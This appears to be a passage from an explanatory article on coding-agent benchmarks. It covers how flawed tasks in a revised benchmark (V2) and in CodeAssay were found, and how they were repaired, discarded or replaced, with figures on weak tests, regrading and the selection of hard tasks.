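On V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Clearer requests account for part of the rise from the old scores. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired requests, 18 of which every earlier system had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

In one task, agents had to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac. When vuls couldn't read an application's name, the tests required it to report "Sample" for a folder called `Sample.app`. The agents' code reported "Sample.app" because the request didn't say to remove the ending. Once the request included that instruction, all five systems in the comparison passed.

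These results are good evidence that V2 rarely rejects correct work, but much weaker evidence that it rejects wrong work. The engineers added only one assertion and no new tests, so they dealt with weak tests almost entirely by discarding tasks. They repaired or discarded 34 tasks because of weak tests, but OpenAI's reviewers had judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the original benchmark, or about 69 tasks. TestJack also refuted 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes on the original version. Some of those weak tests are probably still in V2. Running TestJack on V2's passing patches would be a useful next step.

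Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks to separate the systems better, and scores on these tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it. Selecting tasks by failure also tends to select defective ones, so experts reviewed the 54 candidates again and removed three. Engineers edited the requests for 39 of the remaining tasks after the selection, so some may have become easier than the failures suggested.

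### Repairing, discarding or replacing a task

Repairing a task preserves the work that went into it and keeps the benchmark's mix of problems. Repair works best when the request leaves out a requirement, because a short addition is often enough. Weak tests are harder to repair, since somebody has to write new ones and make sure they aren't too strict.

In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of repair to their benchmark of short Python problems. One of the researchers, who hadn't written the tasks, tried to break each one. Of the first 138 tasks, 87 had at least one defect. For 59 of them, the reviewer found a wrong solution that passed the tests. The tests for 28 required something the description didn't mention, and seven reference solutions failed or contradicted their tests. The team repaired all but three of the 138 tasks and increased the number of assertions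 in the remaining tests by about half.

Siddeeq and colleagues then regraded 1,890 programs that models had already written from the repaired descriptions, so this comparison isolates the change in grading. Grades changed for 170 programs, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The average score only rose from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points, so a stable average doesn't show that a repair was unnecessary.

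Even the repaired tests had gaps. The hidden tests caught 74.8% of the small faults that a mutation tool put into the reference solutions, although the full test suites ran 98.5% of the code. Some of the uncaught changes may have been harmless.

Discarding a flawed task is quicker than repairing it, and makes sense when a fair repair would give away the solution. But it shrinks the benchmark and can change what it measures. If maintainers always discard tasks that are hard to test, the benchmark will contain fewer of them, even though users still bring such work to agents. V2 lost 12% of its tasks, including 33 whose main fault was weak tests. Better tests might have kept many of those 33 in the benchmark.

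Replacing old tasks with new ones also reduces the risk that models remember the answers, but it is the most expensive option and can introduce new defects. DeepSWE uses original tasks partly to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks had inherited, yet a third of its usable tasks gave full marks to an incomplete reference solution. New tasks need the same checks as old ones, preferably before anyone publishes a score.

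For most benchmarks, it seems best to add missing information to a request when the addition is short and doesn't reveal the solution, and to add a test when the request clearly supports it. Maintainers can discard tasks that can't be repaired this way and write replacements if too few remain. They can regrade saved patches if they change only the tests, as Siddeeq and colleagues did with their programs, but they have to run the agents again if they change a request.
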